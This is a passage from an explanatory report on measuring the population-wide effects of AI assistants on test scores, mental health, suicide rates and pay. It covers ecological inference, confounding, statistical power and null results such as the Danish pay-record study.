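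The method also misses any harm that affects both outcomes equally. If 2 of the 7 points lost in the invented example come from pupils losing patience with every kind of hard problem, scores on written and graph problems both fall by those 2 points, so the comparison cancels them out and the estimated effect of universal use is −5 instead of −7. Researchers can look for such a loss by checking whether the control outcome itself fell over time. In the ALEKS data, supervised scores on graph problems stayed roughly flat after 2022, which is some evidence against a large general decline, although other changes could have hidden one.

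A suitable control outcome is harder to find for mental health than for maths. Loneliness, anxiety and poor sleep affect one another, so an assistant that changed one would probably change the others. Assistants would not affect how often people break bones, but so few of the other influences on mood affect broken bones that subtracting changes in the fracture rate would remove very little of those influences' effect.

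A well-measured effect can be harmless, as saying "meticulous" on a podcast is. The speech studies matter because they suggest that assistants can change what a population does even when no assistant is helping, and harmful habits might spread in the same way. But opinions may be harder to change than vocabulary, since eight weeks of covert argument barely moved them in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

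## Inferring effects from area averages

Even when almost everyone has some contact with AI assistants, people use them more in some places than in others. Technology companies publish estimates of use by country, state and county, and governments publish test scores, deaths and election results for the same places. A researcher can combine these figures to check whether places with more use have worse outcomes, without waiting for a ban or asking people when they started using assistants.

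Drawing conclusions about individuals from averages for areas or groups is called ecological inference, and social scientists have distrusted it for over 70 years. Their distrust is justified in studies of how users differ from non-users, but less so in studies of how assistants affect a whole population.

### Immigrants and illiteracy in 1930

The standard warning against inferring individual effects from area averages comes from sociology. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) used the 1930 US census to compare correlations across individuals with correlations across places.

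| Correlation across | Foreign birth and illiteracy | Being Black and illiteracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | +0.118 | +0.203 |
| 48 states | −0.526 | +0.773 |
| Nine regions | −0.619 | +0.946 |

Among people aged ten or over, 9.9% of immigrants and 3.1% of people born in the US were illiterate. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where most people born in the US could read. The correlation between race and illiteracy has the same sign across regions as across individuals, but it is more than four times as large across regions.

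Area figures give only totals. If a state is 20% foreign-born and 5% illiterate, the illiterate people could all be foreign-born or all be native-born, and the state's figures would be the same. Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot substitute for correlations between individuals. He also assumed that researchers who used area figures did so to learn about individuals.

The same reversal can easily happen with assistants. The three towns below are equal in size and have the same effects as the earlier invented examples (β = −2 and γ = −5). They differ in how well people would have done on an unaided test if assistants had never existed.

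| Town | Share who use assistants | Average without assistants | Users' average | Non-users' average | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 97.9 |
| B | 50% | 103 | 98.5 | 100.5 | 99.5 |
| C | 70% | 106 | 100.5 | 102.5 | 101.1 |

Users score 2 points lower than non-users in every town, and every town would do better without assistants. But the towns with more use have higher averages, so a chart of the three towns makes assistants look helpful. Town C has the highest average because its people would have averaged 106 without assistants, perhaps because more of them went to university.

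### Goodman's regression

Leo Goodman proposed the classic way to get from areas to individuals in 1953. It starts from an equation that is always true:

area average = (share of users × users' average) + (share of non-users × non-users' average).

Each area supplies one equation with two unknowns, the users' average and the non-users' average. Goodman assumed that neither average is related to the share of users in the area, which is called the constancy assumption. If it holds, area averages plotted against the share of users lie along a straight line, apart from random scatter. The researcher can fit that line and extend it to 0% use to estimate the non-users' average, and to 100% to estimate the users' average.

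Suppose that 10% of non-users and 30% of users hold some false belief, wherever they live. A town with 30% use will then have 16% believers, and a town with 60% use will have 22%. The line through those two points correctly gives 10% at no use and 30% at universal use. In the three towns above, though, the line gives 95.5 for non-users and 103.5 for users, so users appear to be 8 points ahead when they are actually 2 points behind. Constancy fails there because users and non-users both score higher in towns with more use.

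*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives an example from the 1968 US presidential election in which area averages are misleading. In North Carolina, the segregationist George Wallace did best in the counties with the most Black residents, so Goodman's line would suggest that Black voters favoured him. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, 0.3% of Black voters said they had voted for Wallace. His support came from white voters and was highest among those who lived near many Black people.

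For assistants, a shared effect violates constancy even if the towns are otherwise identical. Constancy requires non-users to score the same wherever they live, but with a shared effect they score lower where more of their neighbours use assistants. If all three towns had started at 100, their averages would be 97.9, 96.5 and 95.1. Goodman's line would then show users scoring 7 points below non-users, although the gap within each town is only 2.

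### Bounds that need no assumption

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published a more cautious method in the same year as Goodman, which only rules out answers that are inconsistent with the totals. It works for outcomes that have a minimum and a maximum, such as the percentage of people who fail a test.

Take an area of 100 adults in which 30 fail an unaided test and 60 use assistants. The 30 failures could all be users, which would make the users' failure rate 50%, or they could all be among the 40 non-users, which would make the non-users' rate 75%. If 95 of the 100 use assistants, there are only five non-users, so at least 25 of the failures must be users. In general, if T is the share who fail and X the share who use assistants,

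- the users' rate is between (T − (1 − X))/X and T/X;
- the non-users' rate is between (T − X)/(1 − X) and T/(1 − X),

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 counting as 1.

| Failure rate, if 30% fail overall | 60% use assistants | 95% use assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 0% to 50% | 26% to 32% |
| Non-users | 0% to 75% | 0% to 100% |
| Users minus non-users | −75 to +50 points | −74 to +32 points |

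As use spreads, the bounds for users tighten because users become nearly the whole population. The bounds for non-users become useless, so the comparison between the two groups remains almost as uncertain as before. *Information in Ecological Inference* (King, Rosen and Tanner, 2004) shows the same pattern in a real voting precinct that was 88% Black and had 19% turnout. The bounds put Black turnout within a range of about 14 points, but white turnout could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

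Researchers can narrow the bounds by adding a mild assumption. In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) split the overall association into the gap between groups within the same area and the difference between areas within the same group. These correspond to β and γ in the simple model. If both have the same sign, the true gap between the groups lies between Goodman's estimate and that of the "neighbourhood model", which assumes that both groups in an area have the area's average. For Covid vaccination in US counties, the method gave a range of 61% to 81% for Democrats and 33% to 56% for Republicans. The interval for the gap was 67% narrower than the bounds without the assumption.

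Elzayn and colleagues had individual records for about a million people to support their assumption. Without such records, making the same assumption about assistants would be risky. Suppose that β is +1 and γ is −5, as in an earlier example, and that the three towns all start at 100. The method would give an estimate that users score between 0.4 and 4 points lower than non-users. Across the three towns combined, users actually score 0.5 points higher.

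### King's method and its critics

In his 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, the political scientist Gary King combined the bounds with a statistical model. In the area with 60% use, each possible failure rate for users implies one rate for non-users. If 20% of users fail, for instance, 45% of non-users must fail. Each area therefore has a line of possible pairs of rates. King assumed that the true pairs for all the areas form a single bell-shaped cluster, cut off at 0% and 100%. His method uses all the lines to estimate where the cluster is, then estimates each area's rates from the part of its line that fits the cluster best.

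This prevents impossible answers, such as a failure rate of 110%, which Goodman's regression often gives. By 2004, according to King and colleagues, the method seemed to dominate academic research and voting rights lawsuits. But its basic version still assumes that the two rates are unrelated to the share of users, which they call by far its most critical assumption. An extended version lets the rates depend on other characteristics of an area.

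Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1998), in *On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem*, tested King's method on data where they knew the right answers. Its estimates were far from the truth and about as good as Goodman's, while the crude neighbourhood model did better. The method's built-in warnings also failed to distinguish good results from bad ones. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the critics had misunderstood his approach and had refused to share their data and software. The critics' *Rejoinder to King* answered that totals generally cannot determine how subgroups behave, whatever the method. *If the Assumption Fits* argues that the bounds alone are usually too wide to support an interesting claim, so the method has to rely on the assumed shape of the cluster.

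Later tests support the critics' caution. Kuriwaki and McCartan compared old and new methods on voting data with known answers, and every method overestimated how differently racial groups voted. One cause was that Black voters in heavily Black neighbourhoods differed from Black voters elsewhere. Ansolabehere and Rivers, in *Bias in Ecological Regression*, had worked out that Goodman's method exaggerates differences when a group's members vote more alike where there are more of them. These methods could likewise exaggerate the gap between assistant users and non-users if users in heavy-use towns also spend more hours a day with an assistant.

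### What the slope between areas measures

*Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) drops the constancy assumption and lets each group's rate rise or fall with the group's share of the area, much as a shared effect would make it do. The cost is that the method gives ranges instead of single answers. The simple model shows why. Averaging it over everyone in area g gives

Ȳ_g = α_g + (β + γ)X̄_g.

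The personal effect (β) depends on each person's own use, and the shared effect (γ) depends on the area's average use, X̄_g. Once outcomes are averaged over an area, both effects depend on X̄_g, so area averages can be used to estimate only their sum. A β of −2 with a γ of −5 produces the same averages as a β of +3 with a γ of −10, so these averages alone cannot show whether using an assistant helps or harms the user.

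But a government would want to know the sum, β + γ, because it is the effect of universal use on the whole population. Goodman's line gave a 7-point loss, which is the correct value for this sum, though not for the gap between users and non-users. Rose's evidence about soft water also came from comparing places.

A comparison of areas recovers β + γ only under certain conditions. The slope of the best-fitting line through the areas is

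slope = β + γ + Cov(α, X̄)/Var(X̄).

The last term is the slope of the areas' baselines against their use of assistants. It is zero if places that took up assistants would have scored the same without them, on average, as places that did not. In the three towns, the baseline rises by 3 points for each extra 20 percentage points of use, or 15 points over the full range, so the slope of the area averages is −7 + 15 = +8. This is confounding between areas, and adding more towns of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

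Earlier data can remove part of the confounding. Nobody used these assistants before late 2022, when the invented towns' averages were 100, 103 and 106. The averages have since fallen by 2.1, 3.5 and 4.9 points, and the slope of those changes against use is exactly −7. This method is difference-in-differences with different amounts of exposure, and it again relies on parallel trends. If Town B would have gained 1 point without the assistants and Town C 2, perhaps because their schools recovered faster from the pandemic, the same effect of use would produce an estimate of −2 instead of −7.

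Researchers can separate the two effects if they also know which people use assistants, not just how many. If the three towns had the same baseline, the gap between users and non-users within each town would give β, and the fall in non-users' scores from Town A to Town C would give γ. However, non-users in a town where 70% of people use assistants may be quite different from non-users in a town where 30% do.

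### Where people use AI most

In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Microsoft researchers Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced the first consistent estimates of AI use for every US county. They started from anonymised records of which Microsoft customers used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and similar services, mostly on desktop and laptop computers, then adjusted for people's access to devices and the internet. They estimate that 32.9% of working-age people use AI in metropolitan counties, 21.8% in counties with smaller towns and 16.2% in rural counties. Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) gives the highest state figures as 36.3% for Maryland, 35.7% for Utah and 35.3% for Texas, compared with 31.3% nationally.

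AI use differs more between countries. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 17.8% worldwide.

Differences in AI use within the United States are too small to produce large differences in outcomes. If universal use lowered test scores by 0.2 SD, metropolitan counties would score 0.033 SD lower than rural ones because of AI, and Maryland would score 0.01 SD below the national average. To detect Maryland's gap, researchers would have to know the state's baseline to within less than 0.01 SD. The expected difference between the Emirates and the world average is larger, at 0.10 SD, but the other differences between them are larger too.

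The index also seems to measure a narrower kind of use than surveys do. The Ipsos poll described earlier found past-week use among 50% of US adults, which is 1.6 times Microsoft's figure. If real use were 1.6 times the index everywhere, a slope calculated from the index would overstate the effect of universal use by that factor.

The county figures are also partly predictions. Many counties have too few Microsoft customers for a reliable estimate, so the model fills in the gaps using neighbouring counties, the state, the age of the population and how urban the county is. For the smallest counties, the estimates depend almost entirely on this information. A researcher who relates these figures to depression may therefore be relating depression to age and rural life, with hardly any data on AI use. Misra and colleagues describe their estimates as a measurement of use, not as evidence about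 causes.

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found more intense use of Claude, the company's assistant, in rich countries and, within the US, in places with more knowledge workers. In an earlier edition, Anthropic reported that income per person explained much of the difference between countries. People in places with heavy AI use therefore also tend to do well on tests and live longer for many reasons other than AI.

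### Education

Education is the most serious confounder because it is closely linked to AI use and to nearly every outcome researchers want to study. Parikh and colleagues report that 73% of US adults without a high-school diploma rarely or never use AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. People with more education also do better on tests, earn more and tend to be healthier.

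A rough calculation shows how badly this can distort a comparison of areas. If everyone who uses AI more than rarely counts as a user, 27% of the less educated group and 59% of the graduates are users. In towns that contain only these two groups, in different proportions, each extra 10 percentage points of graduates raises AI use by 3.2 percentage points. If graduates would score 10 points higher on the test with or without AI, the same change raises the town's average score by 1 point. From 0% to 100% use, that is a false gain of 31 points. If the true effect were −7 points, the comparison would show a gain of 24.

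The distortion is large because graduates and the less educated group differ by only 32 percentage points in use, so extending the line to universal use multiplies the 10-point difference in scores by about three.

For depression, age could distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Thirteen of the 15 highest-use US counties with at least 10,000 working-age people are in the top 5% for the share of residents aged 18 to 24. Young adults tend to report more depressive symptoms, so college towns could make AI look harmful to mental health even if it had no effect.

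The obvious remedy is to compare places with similar levels of education, age and income. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that such adjustments can work if they include everything that links the share of users to the outcomes. They also note that adjusting for more characteristics leaves less variation in use to learn from. Misra and colleagues' own checks suggest that little would remain. They predicted AI use in each state's larger counties from age, urbanisation and access to technology, without using any data from that state, and the predictions correlated at 0.88 with the full estimates. Those characteristics therefore account for about 77% of the variation in estimated use between large counties, and adjusting for education would remove more.

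National comparisons, such as those between countries in PISA 2025, face the same difficulty with fewer areas.

Researchers could do better with a form of exposure that residents do not choose, such as whether Google answers their searches with an AI summary. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same searches across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025 and recorded how often these summaries appeared. The number of countries with summaries rose from 7 to 229. In most of them, Google showed summaries for 55% to 70% of the searches, but it did so for only 7.4% in Iceland, where over 99% of people are online. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had none.

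Google's decisions cause these differences, so education should matter less than it does for chatbot use. Iceland is an especially useful comparison because it is a rich, well-educated country with few summaries. But it is only one country, and Google's decisions may depend on local laws or languages that also affect outcomes. Icelanders can still use ChatGPT, so the comparison would measure the effect of AI summaries in search, not of assistants in general.

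### Boundaries, and exposure that ignores them

The result of an area comparison can depend on where someone drew the boundaries. Take four equally large towns.

| Town | Share who use assistants | Test average |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 100 |
| Q | 40% | 96 |
| R | 40% | 104 |
| S | 60% | 100 |

Use and scores are unrelated across the four towns. If the government reports P with Q and R with S, one district has 30% use and an average of 98, while the other has 50% use and an average of 102, so assistants look helpful. If it reports P with R and Q with S, the averages are 102 and 98, and assistants look harmful. Robinson's correlations also depended on the boundaries, since both became stronger when he merged the states into nine regions.

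Boundaries that change between two dates can create a false trend. If a reform moves a university suburb from one district to another, AI use and test scores will both seem to rise in the district that gains it, even if no resident's use or score has changed. Researchers can avoid this by rebuilding both years' figures from smaller units with fixed borders. They can also repeat the analysis with several sets of boundaries to see whether the result depends on which set they use.

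People's exposure may not match their address. Misra and colleagues located users by their internet connections, which is imprecise near county borders. Students may use an assistant in a college town while their health records stay in their parents' county. Random errors in measuring use usually flatten the slope, which makes a real harm look smaller.

Parikh and colleagues point out that shared exposure to AI, unlike air pollution, is "non-local". As in the regional comparisons, any part of the shared effect that reaches every area equally drops out of the estimate. If all of the shared effect is national or global, the slope contains only β.

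Differences in use between places may also disappear. The ten US states with the highest Claude use per person accounted for 38% of the total in Anthropic's March 2026 report, down from 40% in the previous report. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that Anthropic expects use per person to even out between states in five to nine years.

Trends between countries are less clear. The 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of Claude use from 45% to 48%. But *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT was growing faster in lower-income countries up to July 2025. If the spread of use between areas halves, researchers need about four times as many areas to estimate the slope as precisely. If 90% of people in every area use assistants, researchers can't estimate the slope at all.

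## What a finding of no effect rules out

A finding of no effect from any of these methods may mean that assistants have little effect, or only that the study was too small or its data too noisy to detect their effect. The covert persuasion experiment, for instance, ruled out a shift in opinion of more than about 4 percentage points, but a smaller shift could still decide a close election.

### The smallest effect a study would usually find

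The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. J-PAL, a research centre known for its trials of anti-poverty programmes, takes "usually" to mean an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level. For a difference between two groups, the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the formula

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × σ × √(1/N_C + 1/N_T),

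where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and N_C and N_T are the numbers of people in the comparison group and the exposed group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it. With 500 people in each group, the minimum detectable effect is 0.18 SD. Such a study would usually find a loss of 0.2 SD and usually miss one of 0.1 SD. Halving the minimum takes four times as many people.

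National death counts include everyone, so they have no sampling error. But the CDC, the US public health agency, warns that even complete counts are subject to random variation. If deaths occur independently, a yearly count that averages D will typically stray from that average by about √D. The change between two years strays by more, because both counts vary:

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × √(D₁ + D₂), or about 4 × √D if the two counts are similar.

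The table applies this to the 2024 suicide counts in the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026).

| Age | Suicides in 2024 | Typical change from chance alone | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 487 | 31 | 87 (18%) |
| 15–19 | 2,106 | 65 | 182 (9%) |
| 20–24 | 3,809 | 87 | 244 (6%) |
| 10–24 together | 6,402 | 113 | 317 (5%) |
| All ages | 48,824 | 312 | 875 (2%) |

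A product that caused 100 extra deaths a year among people aged 10 to 24 would be a disaster, and families and courts might well be able to identify individual cases. But those deaths would raise the yearly count by only 1.6%, less than a third of the change that could go undetected because of random variation alone.

### Ordinary movement is larger than chance

Suicide rates also change from year to year for real reasons unrelated to assistants. Stone, Cammack and Carbone's *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group* gives the CDC's counts of suicides among people aged 10 to 24 from 2018 to 2023. With 2024 added, the yearly counts are 6,807, 6,488, 6,643, 7,126, 6,533, 6,417 and 6,402.

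The typical change from one year to the next (the root mean square) is about 350 deaths, three times the 113 expected from chance alone. Using 350 instead of 113 raises the minimum detectable change to about 980 deaths, or 15%. The 350 figure is uncertain because it comes from only six changes, some of them during the pandemic, and a calmer period would give a lower one. But counting more deaths would not help, just as adding more Italian programmers to a study would still leave only one ban to study.

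A 15% rise in suicides would require a very large effect on users. According to RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), the share of young people who use chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to one in five within a year. If these users started with an average risk of suicide, chatbots would have to raise that risk by about 75% to add 980 deaths. People who ask a chatbot for such advice probably have a higher risk than average, so a smaller percentage increase would probably be enough.

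### Should the curves have moved together?

By early May 2026, the US Senate Judiciary Committee had advanced a bill to ban companion chatbots for under-18s. Omary and Huddleston (2026) argued against it in *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They noted that American suicide rates began rising around 2000, long before chatbots, then levelled off and fell slightly after 2018 while generative AI spread. If chatbots were a meaningful driver of adolescent suicide, they wrote, "the curves should have moved together."

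The first problem is that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so data from 2018 to 2022 provide almost no evidence about chatbots. The suicide rate among people aged 15 to 24 peaked at 15.2 per 100,000 in 2021 and fell most sharply in 2022, to 13.6. When Omary and Huddleston wrote, 2023 and 2024 were the only years with both final counts and widespread chatbots. They also correctly noted that young people have the lowest suicide rate of any age group, but a chatbot could raise a low rate as easily as a high one.

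Their case for the benefits of chatbots also weakens the argument from the trend. They cite a study of about 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 of whom reported, without being asked, that it had saved them from suicide. They suggest that for every tragedy there may be dozens of unobserved good outcomes. If so, the national suicide count reflects only the difference between the deaths chatbots cause and the deaths they prevent. If chatbots caused 300 deaths and prevented 300, the count would not change. The 300 deaths they caused would still matter, because a company might be able to prevent them without losing the benefits.

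### A crisis line that started four months earlier

The larger problem is that the suicide rate would have changed even without chatbots. In July 2022 the United States introduced 988, a number anyone in the country can call or text in a suicidal crisis. It replaced a ten-digit number and came with more than $1.5 billion in extra funding.

AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes a study in the medical journal *JAMA* in which Patel, Liu and Jena estimated the lifeline's effect. They fitted a time-series model to monthly suicides from 1999 onwards and projected how many people aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024. They projected 39,901 deaths, but there were 35,529, which is 11.0% fewer (interval 8.7% to 13.1%).

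| Group | Rise in calls answered | Suicides relative to projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–34, ten states where calls grew most | 146% | −18.2% |
| Ages 15–34, ten states where calls grew least | 24% | −10.6% |
| Ages 65 and over, nationally | – | −4.5% |

Cancer deaths, used as a control outcome, did not change significantly. There was no comparable fall in suicides among young people in England, which had no similar launch.

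The state results support a role for the crisis line but also suggest that much of the fall had other causes. Suicides fell by more than a tenth even in the ten states where calls grew least, and the 30 states in the middle probably did no better. The top ten states account for about 14% of US suicides at all ages and the bottom ten for about 23%, so a national fall of 11.0% implies a fall of roughly 9.5% in the middle 30. This estimate is rough because it weights states by deaths at all ages, but if suicides fell steadily as calls grew, the decline in the middle states would have been between those of the other two groups. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who was not involved in the study, says that states where 988 grew most may also have invested more in other kinds of prevention.

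Something pushed suicides below their projected level, so the national trend can't show whether chatbots added deaths or prevented them. At the projected pace, about 16,000 people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide each year, and about 14,200 did. If the crisis line and other changes would have cut deaths by 15%, chatbots could have added about 650 deaths a year and the total would be the same. If those changes had no effect, chatbots could have prevented about 1,750 a year. A benefit is conceivable, since Ueda-Ballmer found in a survey that far more people named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support.

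The trend argument does rule out a very large net effect. Suicides at ages 10 to 24 fell by 2% between 2022 and 2024. Two-year changes since 2018 have typically been about 440 deaths, and doubling that gives an allowance of about 13% for ordinary variation. With that allowance, if the crisis line and the changes that accompanied it also cut suicides in this age group by 11%, chatbots could have added about 25% at most. For chatbots to have doubled youth suicide by 2024, other causes would have had to halve it over the same period.

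### Blaming AI for a rise

Chance variation also limits claims that AI has caused a rise in suicides. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, used death records available by May 2026 to count 48,789 suicides in 2025, 35 fewer than in 2024. By September, KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reported a rise of nearly 250. Both changes are smaller than the change of 312 that chance typically produces, and the direction depended on when the deaths were counted.

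Some rises are far too large to be chance but began too early for AI assistants to have started them. The suicide rate among American girls aged 10 to 14 more than quadrupled between 2007 and 2024 (Williams, 2026, *Girls’ suicide rate among ages 10 to 14 soars, study finds*), and ChatGPT existed for about two of those 17 years.

Emergency department visits are a more sensitive measure than deaths, because suspected suicide attempts are much more common. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, recorded about 39,500 such visits by people aged 12 to 17 in 2025 at the hospitals they tracked, enough to detect a change of 2% if chance were the only source of variation. The number of these visits rose by only 2% from 2024 to 2025. Their share of all emergency visits in that age group rose by 7.6%, mostly because visits for all reasons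 fell by 5%.

### Danish pay records

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a much more informative null result from Denmark. The researchers surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of everyone's pay and hours, so the researchers could compare users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

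Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged use and 4% if it didn't, but the registers showed the same gaps before ChatGPT. By December 2024, users' pay and hours had not changed relative to non-users', and the intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not changed either, to within 2%.

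The formula predicts a limit of about this size. After adjustment for occupation, age, gender and experience, individual earnings changes had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. With 25,000 workers divided equally between users and non-users, the minimum detectable effect would be 2.8 × 30 × √(2/12,500), or about 1.1%. Detecting an effect of 0.2% would take about 700,000 workers. The limit also depends on the analysis. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), used the same surveys with pay data only to June 2024 and ruled out effects above 1%.

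Humlum and Vestergaard also showed that their method could find an effect. Users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, and the gap appeared only after that date. If every outcome had shown no effect, a reader might suspect that the survey had failed to identify real users. They also separately examined people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day, and found no change in their pay.

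How surprising the result is depends on how large an effect one should have expected. In the earlier version, users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working time. If employers had passed all of that on as pay, the later study should have detected the effect. If they had passed on half, the effect would have been 1.4%, which the study cannot exclude.

Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that large changes in work had not yet reached people's pay. In workplaces with chatbot initiatives, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and most users spent the time they saved on other work. In a summary for RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum warns that anyone who looks only at employment and wages will miss the transformation. He may be right, but the pay data can't confirm it, because they would look the same if chatbots had made little difference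 to what workers produce. The researchers also mention that workers may overestimate the benefits.

### Would Denmark's comparison see a shared effect?

Comparing users with non-users estimates β, the effect of a person's own use, but cancels out γ, the effect shared by both groups, however good the records are. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept" and, unusually, test for it in several ways.

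They found that non-users in workplaces that encouraged chatbots fared about as well as non-users elsewhere. This makes a large shared effect within workplaces unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one that spreads through the whole labour market. They also found that the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%. That check could detect a large shared effect on those occupations but could miss a small one. If their hours fell by 2% and everyone else's stayed the same, their share of hours would fall only from 20% to 19.7%.

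Their third argument comes from a model of the labour market in which adopters affect non-adopters only if the adopters' own hiring or pay changes. Since neither changed, the model implies a negligible effect on everyone else. But employers can also react to chatbots they haven't adopted, for example by freezing recruitment because they expect to need fewer people. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would bias their estimates towards zero.

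This matters most for young workers. The early-career share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from around 8%. The researchers calculate that workplaces' adoption of chatbots can explain at most 0.14 points of that. The rest of the decline, at least 0.46 points, affected adopters and non-adopters alike. A shared effect would produce this pattern, but so would a weak economy, and comparing adopters with non-adopters can't separate the two.

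Among non-users, 99.5% said chatbots had not affected their earnings. This is reassuring about obvious pay cuts, but people may not notice that they would have had a pay rise without chatbots. The survey also covered only people who had jobs in these occupations, so it missed anyone employers had decided not to hire. It did detect some shared effects on the work itself. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of chatbots, mostly dealing with pupils' AI use.

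### Averages that hide opposite changes

A harm concentrated in one group could be hidden in the total for the whole population. For example, the overall age-adjusted US suicide rate fell by 0.8% between 2018 and 2023, but Stone and colleagues found that among people aged 10 to 24 it rose by 29.4% for Black Americans and fell by 14.8% for white Americans. Nobody has shown that chatbots played a part in either change.

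Looking at groups separately makes the estimates less precise. There were 945 suicides among Black Americans aged 10 to 24 in 2023, so even if chance were the only source of variation, the smallest detectable change would be 13%, compared with 5% for the whole age group. Death certificates also may not record what sets apart the people most at risk from chatbots. If the danger is greatest for people with delusions who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, dividing the figures by age, sex and race will hardly help detect it.

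The Danish study used a survey to check for offsetting effects more directly. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. The average effect of zero therefore probably doesn't hide large gains for some workers and large losses for others, at least not ones they had noticed.

### Harms that take years

A null result applies only to the amount of exposure people have had so far. Suppose a harm appears after three years of use and lowers each user's test score by 7 points. Suppose also that 10% of a country's people have started using assistants by the end of 2023, 30% by the end of 2024, 50% by the end of 2025 and 70% by the end of 2026. At the end of 2026, only the first 10% have been using them for three years, so the average score has fallen by 0.7 points. A study with a minimum detectable effect of 1 point would probably find nothing then, but the average will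 fall by another 4.2 points as the remaining users reach three years of use, even if nobody else starts.

Humlum and Vestergaard partly dealt with this by looking separately at people who were already using chatbots in late 2023. Their pay had not changed either, which counts against an effect that takes a year or so to appear but is little evidence either way about one that takes five. The suicide figures for 2024 are also a poor guide to the present, because more young people have since begun asking chatbots for advice and the chatbots have changed.

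### False alarms

The obvious response to small groups and slow harms is to monitor more outcomes in more groups. But at the 5% threshold, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With k independent tests, the expected number of false alarms is 0.05k, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

Stone and colleagues' table contains 74 comparisons between years. If no rate had changed, about four would have been significant by chance. Since 22 were significant, most of these changes are probably real, although the table doesn't show which ones may not be. Their tests also allow only for chance variation in the number of deaths, so a significant change may still be part of a rate's ordinary year-to-year variation.

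Suppose a health agency monitors 20 outcomes, such as self-harm, insomnia and eating disorders, for each sex in five age groups, which makes 200 tests a year. If assistants have no effect and nothing else changes, the agency should still expect ten false alarms a year, about five of which will look like harm. A journalist who hears only about those five will have what looks like convincing evidence of harm every year.

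The agency can avoid most false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With 200 tests, the threshold becomes 0.00025, and the 2.8 in the formulas rises to 4.5. The smallest detectable change in suicides at ages 10 to 24, allowing only for chance variation, then grows from 317 deaths to 509, so the agency would miss more real harms. To miss fewer, it can instead treat each alarm as a lead and test it again in another country's data. If the two countries' figures vary independently, a false alarm has only a 2.5% chance of appearing there in the same direction.

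## Setting up measurement before the next release

Much of the evidence so far comes from events that nobody planned as research, such as a privacy dispute in Italy or a Chinese education bureau's survey of pupils, most of whom had already started using AI. Researchers had to use whatever tests, dates and comparison groups were available. Companies keep releasing new assistants and features, and researchers who prepare before a release can choose the tests and dates themselves and sometimes arrange the comparison groups too.

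### A named harm and a fixed panel

The first step is to write down the harm, who would suffer it and which measure would show it. "AI weakens thinking" is too vague to test, so researchers could instead test whether, within two years, 14-year-olds in regions with a new homework feature score at least 0.05 SD lower on an unaided maths test than they would have without the feature. Naming one main outcome also avoids most of the false alarms that would come from monitoring 200 outcomes.

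Parikh and colleagues outline a study of this kind for depression. It would recruit adolescents aged 13 to 17 who have never been diagnosed with depression, follow their chatbot use for 12 months and count new depressive episodes. Excluding those with an earlier diagnosis makes it less likely that depression led to the chatbot use, although a teenager whose mood is already worsening could still turn to a chatbot before being diagnosed. Another limitation is that the study would estimate only the personal effect β.

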